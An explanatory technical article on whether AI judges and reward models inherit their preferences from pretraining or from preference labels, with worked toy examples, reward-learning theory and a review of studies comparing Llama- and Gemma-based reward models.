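# How much of an AI judge's verdict comes from pretraining rather than preference labels

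## What an AI judge is and where its preferences can come from

An AI judge is a language model that scores or compares answers, usually ones written by other language models. Developers use judges to pick the best of several drafts, filter training data and rank competing systems. They also use a judge's scores as the reward when training chat models by reinforcement learning, so the judge's preferences can spread to those models.

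Every AI judge begins as a pretrained model, which is trained only to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a large text corpus. Developers later shape its verdicts with preference labels, which record which of two answers a person or an AI preferred. A tendency in the verdicts may therefore come from the labels or from the pretrained model. An inherited preference is a tendency that comes from the pretrained model.

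### Reward models and prompted judges

AI judges come in two main kinds. A reward model is a language model with an added output that gives each answer a number, and developers train it on preference labels. A prompted judge is a chat model that someone asks to pick the better answer or score an answer. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) calls these discriminative and generative rewards. Its generative group includes some models that developers trained specifically to write verdicts, so the two kinds are not sharply separated.

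*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) reproduces a typical judging prompt, from the chat benchmark MT-Bench. The prompt instructs the model to compare the answers impartially on helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, then give a short explanation, then give a letter for the winner or for a tie. The model must also ignore the order of the answers, their length and the names of the assistants.

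Reward models and prompted judges do the same job well enough to be ranked together. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested both on 1,865 prompts, most of which required picking the one correct answer out of four. In mid-2025 the top reward model, built on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, averaged 84.1, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, used as a prompted judge, averaged 79.5.

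The influence of pretraining is easier to isolate in reward models than in prompted judges. Anyone with open model weights can train two reward models on the same labels, starting from different pretrained models. The developer of a prompted judge has already trained it on preference labels, often without publishing the details, and the wording of the prompt also influences the verdict.

### From corpus to verdict

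A pretrained model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Multiplying these probabilities along an answer gives the probability of the whole answer, and researchers usually take the logarithm, which turns the product into a sum. If the two tokens of a short answer have probabilities 0.5 and 0.1, its log-probability is ln 0.5 + ln 0.1, or about −3.0. The closer the value is to zero, the more predictable the text is to the model. Each extra token can only lower the total, so comparisons between answers of different lengths often use the average per token. Before a model is trained on preference labels, log-probability is the nearest thing it has to a preference, although text can be predictable without being good.

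Instruction tuning comes next. Lambert describes it as using the same loss function on example conversations, with only the assistant's side counting towards the loss. Developers often then train the model on preference labels so that its answers suit people better. The released "instruct" or "chat" model is the result of these stages.

Developers build a reward model from a checkpoint taken somewhere along this path. This starting model may be pretrained or instruction-tuned. *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (Gleave and Irving, 2022) describes the usual method, which is to copy the starting model's weights, replace only the final layer with a randomly initialised linear layer that outputs one number, and fine-tune the entire network on preference comparisons.

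Preference labels do not always come from people. Malik and colleagues trained reward models on two collections, one of about 80,000 pairs drawn from existing preference datasets and one of about 270,000 pairs in which GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, had chosen the winner. In the second collection, the labels pass on to the new reward model whatever GPT-4o inherited from its own pretraining.

### One training step

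The standard training rule is the Bradley–Terry model. It sets the chance that one answer beats another to a logistic function of the difference between their rewards:

P(chosen beats rejected) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_chosen − r_rejected))

This probability depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so adding 10 to both doesn't change it. The loss for one labelled pair is the negative logarithm of this probability, so training raises the chosen answer's reward relative to the other's.

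A toy case shows what a single label does. Suppose the starting model represents each answer by just two numbers (real models use thousands), (1, 2) for the chosen answer and (2, 1) for the rejected one. The new final layer has weights 0.5 and 0.1. The rewards are then:

- chosen: 0.5 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.7
- rejected: 0.5 × 2 + 0.1 × 1 = 1.1

The difference is −0.4, which gives the chosen answer a 40% chance of winning and a loss of 0.91. The gradient moves the weights along the difference between the two representations, (−1, 1), scaled by the probability the model got wrong, 0.6. With a step size of 0.5 the weights become about 0.2 and 0.4. The rewards are now 1.0 and 0.8, the chance rises to 55%, and the loss falls to 0.60. (For simplicity only the last layer moves here. In the usual recipe the representations shift as well.)

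A third, unlabelled answer has representation (3, 0). The step lowers its reward from 1.5 to 0.6. A different starting model might represent the labelled pair as (2, 2) and (2, 1), and the third answer again as (3, 0). The pair then differs only in the second number, so the same label changes only the second weight, and the third answer's reward stays at 1.5. The label's effect on the unlabelled answer therefore depends on how the starting model represents the labelled pair.

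### What "comes from pretraining" means

Pretraining and preference labels both shape the same weights, so no one can sort a finished judge's verdicts into those that came from pretraining and those that came from the labels. The claim that a tendency comes from pretraining makes sense as a counterfactual claim about how the verdicts would change if a different pretrained model were trained on the same labels. Similarly, the influence of the labels is how the verdicts would change if the same pretrained model were trained on different ones.

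For example, one could train four reward models, one for each combination of two starting models and two label sets, and count how often each gives the higher score to the longer of two answers.

| Starting model | Label set 1 | Label set 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 60% |
| B | 62% | 52% |

Changing the starting model from A to B lowers the figure by 8 points under either label set, and changing the labels lowers it by 10 points from either starting model. The starting models' averages (65 and 57) are each 4 points from the overall average of 61, and the label sets' averages (66 and 56) are each 5 points from it. The squares of these distances, 16 and 25, add up to the total variance of 41, so the starting model accounts for 16/41 of the variance, or 39%.

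Labels in real collections often lean towards longer answers, so suppose an experimenter replaces set 2 with one balanced for length.

| Starting model | Label set 1 | Length-balanced set |
|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 50% |
| B | 62% | 42% |

The gap between A and B is still 8 points, but the label sets' averages now lie 10 points either side of the overall figure. The variance is now 16 + 100 = 116, so the starting model's share falls to 14%. It falls because the experimenter chose a more drastic alternative for the labels, even though A and B are unchanged.

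So the share of a judge's verdict that comes from pretraining depends on which models and label sets are compared. A study of two similar starting models and two very different label sets will make pretraining look unimportant. The gap in points is easier to apply to other studies, though it can also depend on the labels. If B had come out at 50% with the balanced set, the 8-point gap would have vanished there but remained under set 1, which would mean that some labels remove the inherited difference and others don't.

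### Three traps

Real studies fall short of the clean two-by-two design in ways that bear on almost everything researchers have found about inherited preferences.

In work on reward models, "base model" often means only the model that training started from, which may already have been trained on preference labels. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) reports that reward models differ in their values according to the model they were built on, but its own training runs started from the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B. Malik and colleagues describe starting from a fine-tuned model as standard practice. A difference in values between two such reward models combines the effects of the two pretraining corpora with those of any instruction data and preference labels that Meta and Google had already used.

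A reward model's performance depends partly on the training its starting model has already had. Malik and colleagues trained reward models on the same combined set of preference labels, starting from different versions of Llama 3.1 8B. The best run from the pretrained model scored 64.9 on their benchmark, while the best from Meta's instruction-tuned version scored 72.8. Reward models built from three checkpoints of Tulu 3, the Allen Institute for AI's fine-tuning of the same pretrained model, scored between 68.2 and 68.7. The second and third checkpoints, successive stages of one recipe, had already been trained on the Tulu preference data. Those data were also part of the reward models' training set, so these two were trained on some of the same labels twice.

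Tuning a pretrained model before training it as a reward model does not always improve the result. *Everyone Deserves a Reward* (Cheng, Xie and colleagues, 2023) compared LLaMA-7B with Alpaca-7B, the same model after tuning on 52,000 machine-written examples, and found, unexpectedly, that the tuned version made the worse reward model. The comparison measured accuracy, which reveals little about values or style, but it shows that two reward models can share a pretrained model and still differ because their starting models differ. One remedy is to repeat a measurement on the purely pretrained checkpoint, as Christian and colleagues did with log-probabilities.

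**Tendencies that every model shares.** Comparing A with B shows only how they differ. In the first invented table, the average judge picks the longer answer 61% of the time, 11 points above an even split, and the variance calculation does not explain those 11 points. The longer answers may have been better, or both label sets may have favored length. It may also be that all large text corpora teach models to expect long answers, in which case much of the preference could come from pretraining even though comparing the models would show none of it.

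*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) describes a chat model trained against an ensemble of five reward models, each built on a separately pretrained version of T5, a Google language model. The share of the chat model's answers in list format rose to roughly 50%, and it rose to the same level with three of the five reward models used singly. In the preference labels, about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers were lists. Averaging the five reward models did not help because they erred in the same direction. The result shows that a set of judges can share a strong tendency that a simple count in the labels would miss. It does not prove that the preference for lists came from pretraining, because the labels may have rewarded some other feature that lists happen to have, and reinforcement learning magnifies small preferences.

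A model family is one developer's line of models, such as Llama, Gemma or Qwen. Families differ not only in training text but also in architecture, training length and tokenizer, the component that cuts text into tokens. *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi et al., 2025) isolated the tokenizer's effect by training fourteen models of about a billion parameters with the same architecture, dataset, token budget and initialisation. The tokenizers included those of Llama 3.2 and Gemma 2, and the models still performed noticeably differently on standard benchmarks. The control is imperfect because the same number of tokens covers about 471 gigabytes of text with Gemma 2's tokenizer but 100 with one that reads single bytes. The benchmarks also measured accuracy, not preference. Even so, a difference between a Llama judge and a Gemma judge could come partly from their tokenizers.

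A reward model's preferences also depend on the random seed used in pretraining. Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained T5 five times at each of three sizes, changing only the seed, which sets the initial weights and the sample drawn from a single corpus. They then fine-tuned each copy five times on the same labels, with a different seed each time. The 25 reward models of the largest size had similar accuracy on held-out summarisation pairs, with a mean of 71.4% and a standard deviation of 0.8. But when two of them picked the best of 16 new summaries, they agreed only 57% of the time if they differed just in fine-tuning seed, and 40% if they also came from different pretraining runs. Random picks would agree about 6% of the time. Changing the pretraining seed therefore lowered agreement by 17 points, even though the corpus was the same.

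Other work on the effects of seeds is mixed. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, found that the next-token probabilities of models differing only in seed first converge, then diverge, then slowly converge again, though smaller models never fully reconverge. *PolyPythias* (2025), which added 45 pretraining runs of small models with new seeds, reports highly consistent training dynamics except in some outlier runs. The two results are compatible if overall behaviour is stable while individual predictions vary, which is also the pattern in the T5 reward models. For fine-tuning, *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) offers averaging over seeds as a partial remedy. Its bias scores varied moderately across three seeds on the same instruction data, and some biases were strong under one seed and nearly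 absent under another, but the averages closely tracked the original fully tuned model.

Christian and colleagues argue that random seeds cannot explain their result, since the contrast between Llama and Gemma recurs across minor versions and across sizes from 1 to 70 billion parameters. That is a good argument against chance, but it does not separate the effect of the corpus from that of the architecture or the tokenizer, which also tend to stay much the same within a family. To attribute a preference to the corpus, an experimenter has to change only the corpus.

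## What reward-learning theory says labels can and cannot fix

Two reward models can agree on every labelled pair and still rank other answers differently. One reason is that labels constrain only the difference between two answers' rewards, normally for the same prompt. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, call two reward functions equivalent if they differ only by a term that depends on the prompt, and prove that equivalent functions give the same preferences. This term doesn't affect how a judge ranks answers to one prompt, but it can cause trouble when a developer filters training data by keeping everything above a single cut-off score.

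Pairs that nobody labelled are a bigger problem. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out what a learner could recover from unlimited comparisons in an idealised decision problem. If the comparisons cover every possible behaviour, and the labellers' mistakes follow the Bradley–Terry rule, the data determine the reward of everything that can happen. The mistakes help because an option that wins 90% of the time must have a larger lead in reward than one that wins 60%, while error-free labels would give only the order. But Skalse and colleagues note that if the learner faces very different situations after training, the learnt reward depends mostly on the learner's inductive bias, meaning whatever leads it to one solution among the many that fit the data. In a reward model, much of that bias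 comes from the starting model.

Real label sets cover a tiny fraction of possible answers. *ResponseRank* (2025) applies the classical results to reward models and concludes that rewards can be compared only between items or features connected by similar training comparisons. For example, thousands of labels on poems may not determine how a model ranks two legal letters.

The general name for this problem is underspecification, which means that many different models fit the training data and score equally well on the usual accuracy test. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) demonstrated it with BERT, an early Google language model, by fine-tuning each of five pretraining checkpoints 20 times with different random seeds. The resulting models varied substantially in how much they relied on stereotypes as shortcuts. The T5 reward models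 with different pretraining seeds are another example.

Some of the disagreement between reward models does not come from the starting model. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) scored the same answers with ten reward models built on one starting model, Gemma-2B-IT, and one set of labels. Their scores differed by more than a constant offset. Nine of the ten reward outputs were added only after a period of shared training, so fully separate runs would probably have differed more.

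### How a new reward output picks up old associations

A reward model's scores can inherit something from pretraining even though its final layer is new, as an extension of the earlier toy case shows. Suppose the two numbers that represent each answer now stand for detail and warmth. The reward is r = w·h, where h is the representation and w is the new layer's weights, which start at (0, 0). People label pairs of answers written to differ only in detail, and they always choose the more detailed one.

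Starting model A represents the difference between the chosen and rejected answers as (1, 0.6), perhaps because detailed explanations in its corpus tended to come from friendly writers. Starting model B represents the same difference as (1, −0.2). Each training step adds a positive multiple of this difference to w. Since w began at zero, it always remains proportional to the difference. (The first step has an error of 0.5, so a step size of 2 makes w exactly equal to it.)

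| | Starting model A | Starting model B |
|---|---|---|
| Weights after training | (1, 0.6) | (1, −0.2) |
| Chance that the more detailed answer wins | 80% | 74% |
| Chance that an answer one unit warmer wins, with equal detail | 65% | 45% |

Both reward models rank every labelled pair correctly, and would do the same on held-out pairs of this kind. No one labelled warmth, yet one model rewards it and the other slightly penalises it.

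More labels of the same kind make the gap wider. If the detailed answer always wins, the loss keeps falling as w grows. When w is three times as large, the chances for the warmer answer are 86% and 35%.

Labels of another kind would remove the inherited difference between A and B. Suppose people also compare answers that differ only in warmth, a difference both models represent as (0, 1), and choose each one half the time. Suppose too that the more detailed answer now wins 73% of the time instead of always. The weights that fit both sets of labels are then (1, 0) for both models.

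Labels can override an association if they include pairs that separate the two features. The toy example needs only one extra kind of pair, but real representations have thousands of dimensions, and nobody has a full list of the associations in them. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) gives a general version of this limit for chat models trained directly on preference labels. Comparisons can identify only the directions in the model's parameters that affect the reward gap in at least some of the labelled pairs. With labels on detail alone, the toy example has just one such direction. If w had started from small random numbers, as it usually does, the part of w at right angles to that direction would have kept its random value. This is one way two runs from the same starting model can end up disagreeing.

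Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, derive a general formula for how the single training step worked through earlier, in which only the final layer learns, affects any other answer:

change in reward = η × (1 − p) × h_new · (h_chosen − h_rejected)

Here η is the step size and p is the probability the model assigned to the correct label. People choose which answer in the pair is better, but the starting model supplies all three representations. Training the whole network, as developers usually do, adds terms that depend on the architecture. Razin and colleagues trained whole networks in their experiments and found that the main predictions still held.

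### The optimum of KL-regularised training

A prompted judge has no separate reward output, so pretraining reaches its verdicts by a different route. When developers train a chat model by reinforcement learning, they usually reward good answers and penalise departures from the model they began with. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average log ratio between the new model's probabilities and the old ones. For a prompt x and an answer y, training looks for the model π that maximises

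average of r(x, y) − (1/β) × KL(π ‖ π₀)

where π₀ is the model before this training and a larger β gives the reward more weight against the penalty.

Multiplying by −β turns this into a search for the π that minimises the average, over its own answers, of

log [π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)] − β r(x, y)

Now define a new distribution

π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) e^(β r(x, y)) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the sum of the numerators over all answers, so that the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting π* into the previous expression gives KL(π ‖ π*) − log Z(x). The second term does not depend on π. The first is never negative, and is zero only when π and π* are identical, so π* is the optimum.

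Each answer's new probability is thus its old probability multiplied by a factor that depends on the reward, and then rescaled. Suppose a chat model acts as a judge and, before training, picks the first of two answers with probability 0.8 and the second with probability 0.2. The second is better, so picking it earns a reward of 1 and picking the first earns 0, and β is 2. Before rescaling, the new values are 0.8 for the first answer and 0.2 × e² = 1.48 for the second, so the trained judge picks the better answer 65% of the time. It would have done so 88% of the time if it had started with no preference, so the initial preference still affects its verdicts even when the reward is perfect and training has reached its optimum.

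Solving the formula for the reward gives

r(x, y) = (1/β) log [π*(y|x) / π₀(y|x)] + (1/β) log Z(x)

The first term is the implicit reward, which anyone can compute from the two models' probabilities. In the example, it is −0.41 for the first answer and 0.59 for the second, so the gap is 1, as it should be. The prompt-dependent term adds 0.41 to both.

Rafailov and colleagues put β in front of the penalty instead, so in their notation the exponent is r/β and the implicit reward is β times the log ratio. Their method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), inserts this implicit reward into the Bradley–Terry formula. The prompt-dependent term cancels, so a developer can train the chat model on preference labels without building a separate reward model. Christian and colleagues use a weighted version of the log ratio to compare Llama with Gemma. They write the exponent as βr but put β in front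 of the log ratio, where 1/β belongs. This error changes only the scale, so it doesn't affect their rankings of words.

Rafailov and colleagues also prove that a log ratio of this kind can express any set of Bradley–Terry preferences if the original model gives every answer some probability. In principle, then, such a starting model rules out none of these preferences. But the proof does not show that training on a limited set of labels will find the log ratio that expresses them.

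### The claim that next-token prediction already contains a reward

The implicit reward comes from comparing two models. *Generalist Reward Models* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) makes the bolder claim that any single model trained on next-token prediction already contains a good general-purpose reward function, without preference labels.

Li and colleagues base their argument on inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from behaviour by assuming that the behaviour is close to optimal for it. Each token is an action, and the text so far is the state. An action's Q-value is its immediate reward plus the value of what can follow. In their version of the theory, the agent also gets a bonus, with weight α, for keeping its choices varied. The optimal agent then picks each action with probability proportional to e^(Q/α). A language model uses the same formula to turn its logits, the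 raw scores for possible next tokens, into probabilities. Next-token training and this kind of inverse reinforcement learning both maximise the probability of the observed text, so the logits can serve as Q-values.

The rest is bookkeeping. Let V(s) = α log Σ e^(Q(s, a)/α) be the value of the text so far, with the sum running over all possible next tokens a. The reward for adding a token is its Q-value minus the value of the longer text s′ that results:

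r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s′) = α log π(a|s) + V(s) − V(s′)

When the rewards are added up along an answer, every intermediate V appears once with a plus and once with a minus, which leaves

reward of the answer = α × log-probability of the answer + V(prompt)

V(prompt) is the same for every answer to a prompt, so this reward ranks answers by log-probability alone. Li and colleagues acknowledge that an answer that is common in the training data therefore gets a higher reward. *Capturing Nuanced Preferences* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar derivation, then divides by the number of tokens to reduce the effect of length.

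The derivation is sound, but using log-probability to measure quality requires an assumption about the people who wrote the text. Li and colleagues prove that the extracted preferences are close to the true ones if the writers were optimal for the true reward, apart from the variety bonus. Under that assumption, common answers are good answers almost by definition. Rafailov and colleagues give a counterexample in which half of people believe a misconception. A model should capture how common the belief is, but no one wants it to assert the misconception half the time. *LC-ERD* (2026), which builds on the extracted reward, argues that this reward is the unique simplest one under a maximum-entropy assumption. That argument may settle which reward to extract, but it doesn't show that the writers were optimal.

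The guarantee is also weak for answers of ordinary length. It bounds the error in a preference probability by αHε/2, where H is the number of tokens and ε is the largest error in any token's log-probability. With α = 1, 500 tokens and an ε of 0.1, the bound is 25, but an error in a probability cannot exceed 1. At that length, the bound is informative only if ε is below 0.004.

The experiments are more encouraging. On RM-Bench, a benchmark of answer pairs, the extracted reward picked the better answer 70.2% of the time. The best of four trained reward models scored 70.1%, and the best method of prompting for a verdict, using the same model the reward was extracted from, scored 64.6%. The extracted reward beat the best trained model only on chat, by 84.7% to 69.5%, and did slightly worse on maths, code and safety. Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with the extracted reward also raised its average on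 five maths benchmarks from 33.0 to 38.8.

The RM-Bench result is weak evidence about pretraining, however, because the model was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had already gone through instruction tuning. The scoring also departed from the theory by weighting tokens unequally. Each token counted 7% less than the one before, down to a floor of 3% of the first token's weight, so in a 300-token answer the first 49 tokens carried about two thirds of the total weight. With unequal weights, the V terms no longer cancel, and the score is no longer the answer's log-probability. The benchmark result therefore supports this scoring method more than it supports the theorem.

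Another experiment suggests that the extracted reward changes with the prompt. Li and colleagues added system prompts for four fields, including business and entertainment, and each prompt gave the highest accuracy on preferences from its own field. On entertainment preferences, accuracy was 72% with the matching prompt and between 36% and 53% with the others. A model's output probabilities depend heavily on context, so log-probabilities measured under one prompt may not hold under another.

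Gu and colleagues, who support the idea, point out that a model may score "pros and cons" higher than "cons and pros" because the first phrase is more common, even though the two mean the same thing. To reduce this problem, they mix in the probability that the model picks each answer in a multiple-choice question. Li and colleagues, who also support the idea, warn that training a model on its own extracted reward could amplify biases from its training data.

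### Why rewards based on log-probability depend on wording

Razin and colleagues tested how well rewards based on log-probability hold up when the wording changes. They trained ordinary reward models and implicit, DPO-style ones from the same starting models, with the same labels and loss. The two types differed only in whether the reward came from an added output or from the log ratio.

The theory is easiest to follow with one-token answers and fixed representations. The difference between two tokens' log-probabilities after the same prompt then depends only on those tokens' output weights, so a label changes the weights for the chosen and rejected tokens and no others. The implicit reward model therefore gives equal rewards to two tokens that never appeared in training, and its accuracy on them stays at exactly 50%, however good the representations are. An ordinary reward model can rank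 these new tokens correctly if the starting model represents them much like the tokens seen in training.

With longer answers, training can move an implicit reward in the wrong direction. A new answer's reward rises when it repeats tokens from the chosen answer in similar contexts, but can fall when it uses a synonym or another token that would have fit in the same place.

A small experiment produced this reversal. The prompts asked whether the model agreed with a statement, and the researchers wrote four agreeing answers, labelled as preferred, and four disagreeing ones. Both kinds of reward model learned to rank these answers perfectly. On paraphrases of them, the ordinary reward models still scored 100%, while the implicit ones scored about 2%, far below chance. In a related check, the researchers ranked the paraphrased pairs using the direction that the theory predicts for the ordinary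 reward output. This ranked every pair correctly when the starting model was instruction-tuned and roughly 97% of them when it was only pretrained, so pretraining alone had evidently separated most agreeing paraphrases from disagreeing ones along that direction.

The results were less one-sided on larger datasets. Razin and colleagues trained six instruction-tuned models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on either UltraFeedback, a collection of general chat preferences, or RewardMATH, a collection of maths answers.

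| Training labels | Test answers | Ordinary reward model | Implicit reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Same dataset | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Chat | Paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Chat | Maths and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Maths | Same dataset | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Maths | Maths from another benchmark | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Maths | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The implicit reward models did worse when the wording changed but the task stayed the same. They did better when the task changed from chat to maths and code. Dependence on wording does not explain that second result, and Razin and colleagues leave its explanation open.

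They also tested whether the gap arises because an implicit reward model has to learn to write good answers as well as recognise them. In a test on finding routes that visit every point of a graph exactly once, the implicit models recognised 99.3% of correct routes but never produced one, so recognising didn't require writing. The comparison with the original model didn't explain the gap either, because the gap remained when the researchers used the trained model's log-probability alone.

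This undermines the idea that log-probability can simply replace a trained reward model, since both scores depend on the exact tokens in an answer. It does not directly refute Li and colleagues, whose reward uses no preference labels. Log-probability may still be a useful signal where good answers tend to use common wording, as they perhaps do in much of the chat portion of RM-Bench.

Ordinary reward models did well on paraphrases because the starting model represented a reworded answer much like the original. This may be the more important result for inherited preferences, since the same mechanism produced the unlabelled preference for warmth in the toy example. A developer can't simply remove the starting model's influence, because the reward model needs it to handle answers that nobody labelled.

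### What is left to measure

The theory does not predict which preferences a particular reward model will inherit. That depends on which features its starting model links and whether the labels separate them, both of which the formulas take as given. The theory also does not show whether ordinary training on a large, varied label set removes most inherited differences or only the obvious ones. In the toy example, extra labels widened or closed the gap depending on what they compared, so the number of labels alone is a poor guide to the gap's size.

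Researchers also need to test separately whether reward models prefer predictable text. The reward that Li and colleagues extract favours predictable answers by construction, because it includes a log-probability term. An ordinary reward model has no such term, so it would favour predictable text only if the labelled differences happened to correlate with predictability in the starting model's representations.

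## Released reward models compared by the model they were built on

Developers have released reward models built on Llama and on Gemma, and anyone can have both kinds score the same answers. If the two kinds give different verdicts, the starting model may be the reason. This comparison covers reward models that people use, but those models also differ in size, developer and training labels.

### Scoring every possible one-word answer

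*Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) introduced exhaustive token search, in which a reward model scores every token in its vocabulary as the complete answer to a question. The question was "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Gemma's vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens and Llama 3's about 128,000, including word fragments, emoji and pieces of code. Sorting the tokens by reward gives a full ranking, so the result doesn't depend on which answers a researcher chose to sample.

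The search covered ten reward models. Nine ranked in the top twenty on RewardBench, a public leaderboard, in January 2025, and the tenth was the leading model with 2 billion parameters. Six were built on Llama 3 models and four on Gemma 2.

The best-known contrast is between two of these models that one developer trained on the same preference labels. The one built on Gemma 2 2B gave its highest scores to variants of "love", along with "felicity", "wonder", "hope" and "sonder" (the realisation that every passer-by has a life as vivid as one's own). The one built on Llama 3.2 3B scored "freedom" highest, with "love", "opportunity" and "discovery" soon after.

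The two rankings also differed at the bottom. The Gemma model gave its lowest scores mostly to slurs and words for violence, and the Llama model mostly to fragments of code. Christian and colleagues suggested that training for harmlessness had more effect on the Gemma model and training for helpfulness had more effect on the Llama model. That explanation is hard to accept if the labels were the same, and the starting models or their tokenizers are more likely causes.

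To measure such differences across all ten models, the researchers calculated how closely each of the 45 pairs of models agreed in ranking the tokens, then tested which features of a pair predicted agreement. In a 2026 follow-up, Christian and colleagues reported that the choice of starting model explains 27% of the variance.

That figure evidently describes the starting model considered alone. When Christian and colleagues (2025) added developer, parameter count and leaderboard rank to the calculation, similarity in leaderboard rank accounted for most of the explained variation, and the starting model was only marginally significant (p < 0.10). In the best-fitting regression, the coefficient was 0.69 for leaderboard rank and 0.05 for the starting model.

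Both results are hard to interpret. A better starting model tends to produce a higher-ranked reward model, so leaderboard rank is partly an effect of the starting model, and controlling for rank can remove some of the influence being measured. Model family is also closely tied to size in this sample. The three highest-ranked reward models were all built on Gemma 2 27B, and no Llama model in the set had more than 8 billion parameters. So the 27% probably includes some effect of size, and the coefficient of 0.05 may leave out some of the effect of the starting model.

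### Agency and communion

A researcher looking through thousands of tokens can always find striking words like "love" and "freedom". In 2026 Christian and colleagues re-examined the same ten reward models using word lists that psychologists had compiled for other purposes. One list covers agency, meaning the pursuit of individual goals ("success", "skills", "capability"), and communion, meaning relationships with others ("love", "friends", "relationships"). Another, the Moral Foundations Dictionary, covers care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity.

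The researchers scored the listed words as answers to 54 versions of the question. Half asked for the best thing and half for the worst. The versions combined different adjectives, endings such as "ever" or "of all time", and ways of requesting a single word. For each reward model and question, the researchers took the median rank of the words in each category.

When the question asked for the best thing, Llama reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma reward models did, and communion words lower. When it asked for the worst thing, both differences reversed. The reversal matters because a model that scored communion words highly whatever the question would have ranked them high both times.

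The group averages were about 0.4 standard deviations apart (Cohen's d of 0.40 to 0.43), so the two families overlap a great deal. If both groups follow bell curves of equal width, a value drawn from the higher group is larger than one drawn from the lower group about 61% of the time.

The contrast is sharper at the top of the rankings. On average, the ten highest-scoring tokens included 5 communion words and no agency words for the Gemma reward models, against 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words for the Llama ones. The top matters most in practice, because reinforcement learning pushes a chat model towards whatever scores highest. The Llama reward models also had more communion words than agency words in their top ten, so their preference for agency is only relative to the Gemma models.

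The results for moral foundations were less consistent. On the question about the best thing in the world, Llama reward models ranked authority and fairness words higher, and Gemma reward models ranked care, loyalty and sanctity words higher. On the question about the worst thing, only the difference in care reversed as expected. The differences in authority, loyalty and sanctity kept the same direction, and the difference in fairness was not significant. If Gemma reward models valued sanctity more, they should have ranked sanctity words lower than Llama models did as answers for the worst thing. Their higher rankings on both questions look more like a general preference for those words, perhaps because they are more familiar or sound more like answers.

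The p-values, many below 0.001, also need careful interpretation. Ten models can be split into groups of four and six in 210 ways, so a test that reshuffled only the family labels could never give a p-value below 1/210, or about 0.005. The tests must therefore count different questions put to the same reward model as separate observations. They provide good evidence that the contrast holds when the questions are reworded, but much weaker evidence that a new Llama reward model would show it.

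Three developers released reward models on both families, which makes differences between developers less of a concern. However, only the "love" and "freedom" pair is closely matched in size. Its developer also used a training method that preserves the starting model's ability to generate text, and Christian and colleagues note that this could also preserve more of the starting model's biases. Their strongest response to these confounds is to train new reward models on identical labels, as the next section describes.

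### The same contrast before reward training

If the reward models inherited the contrast, it should already be present in the models they were built on. Christian and colleagues checked this by giving Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B the same 54 questions and recording the log-probability of 82 agency and communion nouns as the next token. They used only nouns that were single tokens in both vocabularies.

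The instruction-tuned versions showed the same pattern as the reward models. For the best thing, Llama ranked agency words higher and Gemma ranked communion words higher, and both differences reversed for the worst thing. The purely pretrained versions also showed this pattern, but the combined effect of word category, question type and model was somewhat weaker there, with an F statistic (which compares an effect with the background variation) of 43.2 against 58.3.

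This is the study's most direct evidence that the contrast comes from pretraining, because later tuning can't have created it in these versions. But the test covers only one pretrained model from each family, and its many data points come from near-paraphrases of a single question. It shows that these two models differ in this way, and it doesn't directly test the pretrained versions of larger models in the same families.

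A reward model keeps only part of its pretrained model's ranking. In 2025, Christian and colleagues found that log-probabilities from several Gemma models were messier than rewards, with words such as "The" and "A" near the top of many lists. Among more meaningful words, "God", "Pizza" and "Chocolate" ranked high in pretrained Gemma models but not in the instruction-tuned versions or in any of the ten reward models. Later training evidently removed some of the pretrained models' highly ranked answers but kept the contrast between agency and communion.

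### A score for the difference between two models

Christian and colleagues used the implicit reward, which is based on the log ratio of two models' probabilities, to work out what reward would turn Gemma into Llama. They then ranked tokens by this reward, as they had for real reward models.

The plain log ratio fails at this because it can rank tokens highly that neither model would ever produce. Suppose Gemma gives "Freedom" a probability of 0.1 and Llama gives it 0.5. The log ratio is ln 5, or about 1.6. If Gemma gives a scrap of code a probability of one in a trillion and Llama gives it one in a hundred million, the log ratio is ln 10,000, or about 9.2, so the scrap of code outranks "Freedom".

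Their solution is the mixture-weighted log ratio, which multiplies the log ratio by the average of the two probabilities. With p for the first model's probability and q for the second's:

score = ½ (p + q) × (log q − log p)

In the example, "Freedom" now scores 0.3 × 1.6, or about 0.48, and the scrap of code scores about 0.00000005. Swapping the two models changes the sign of every score but not its size, so the ranking is reversed.

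To choose among eight candidate scores, the researchers fine-tuned a copy of Gemma 2 2B to answer such questions with one of ten authority words, including "obedience", "hierarchy" and "duty". They checked which scores could recover those words by comparing the altered copy with the original. The mixture-weighted log ratio did as well as any other candidate, and they preferred it to its closest rival because it is symmetric. The test shows the score can detect a large, deliberate change, which is easier than detecting a subtle difference between two model families.

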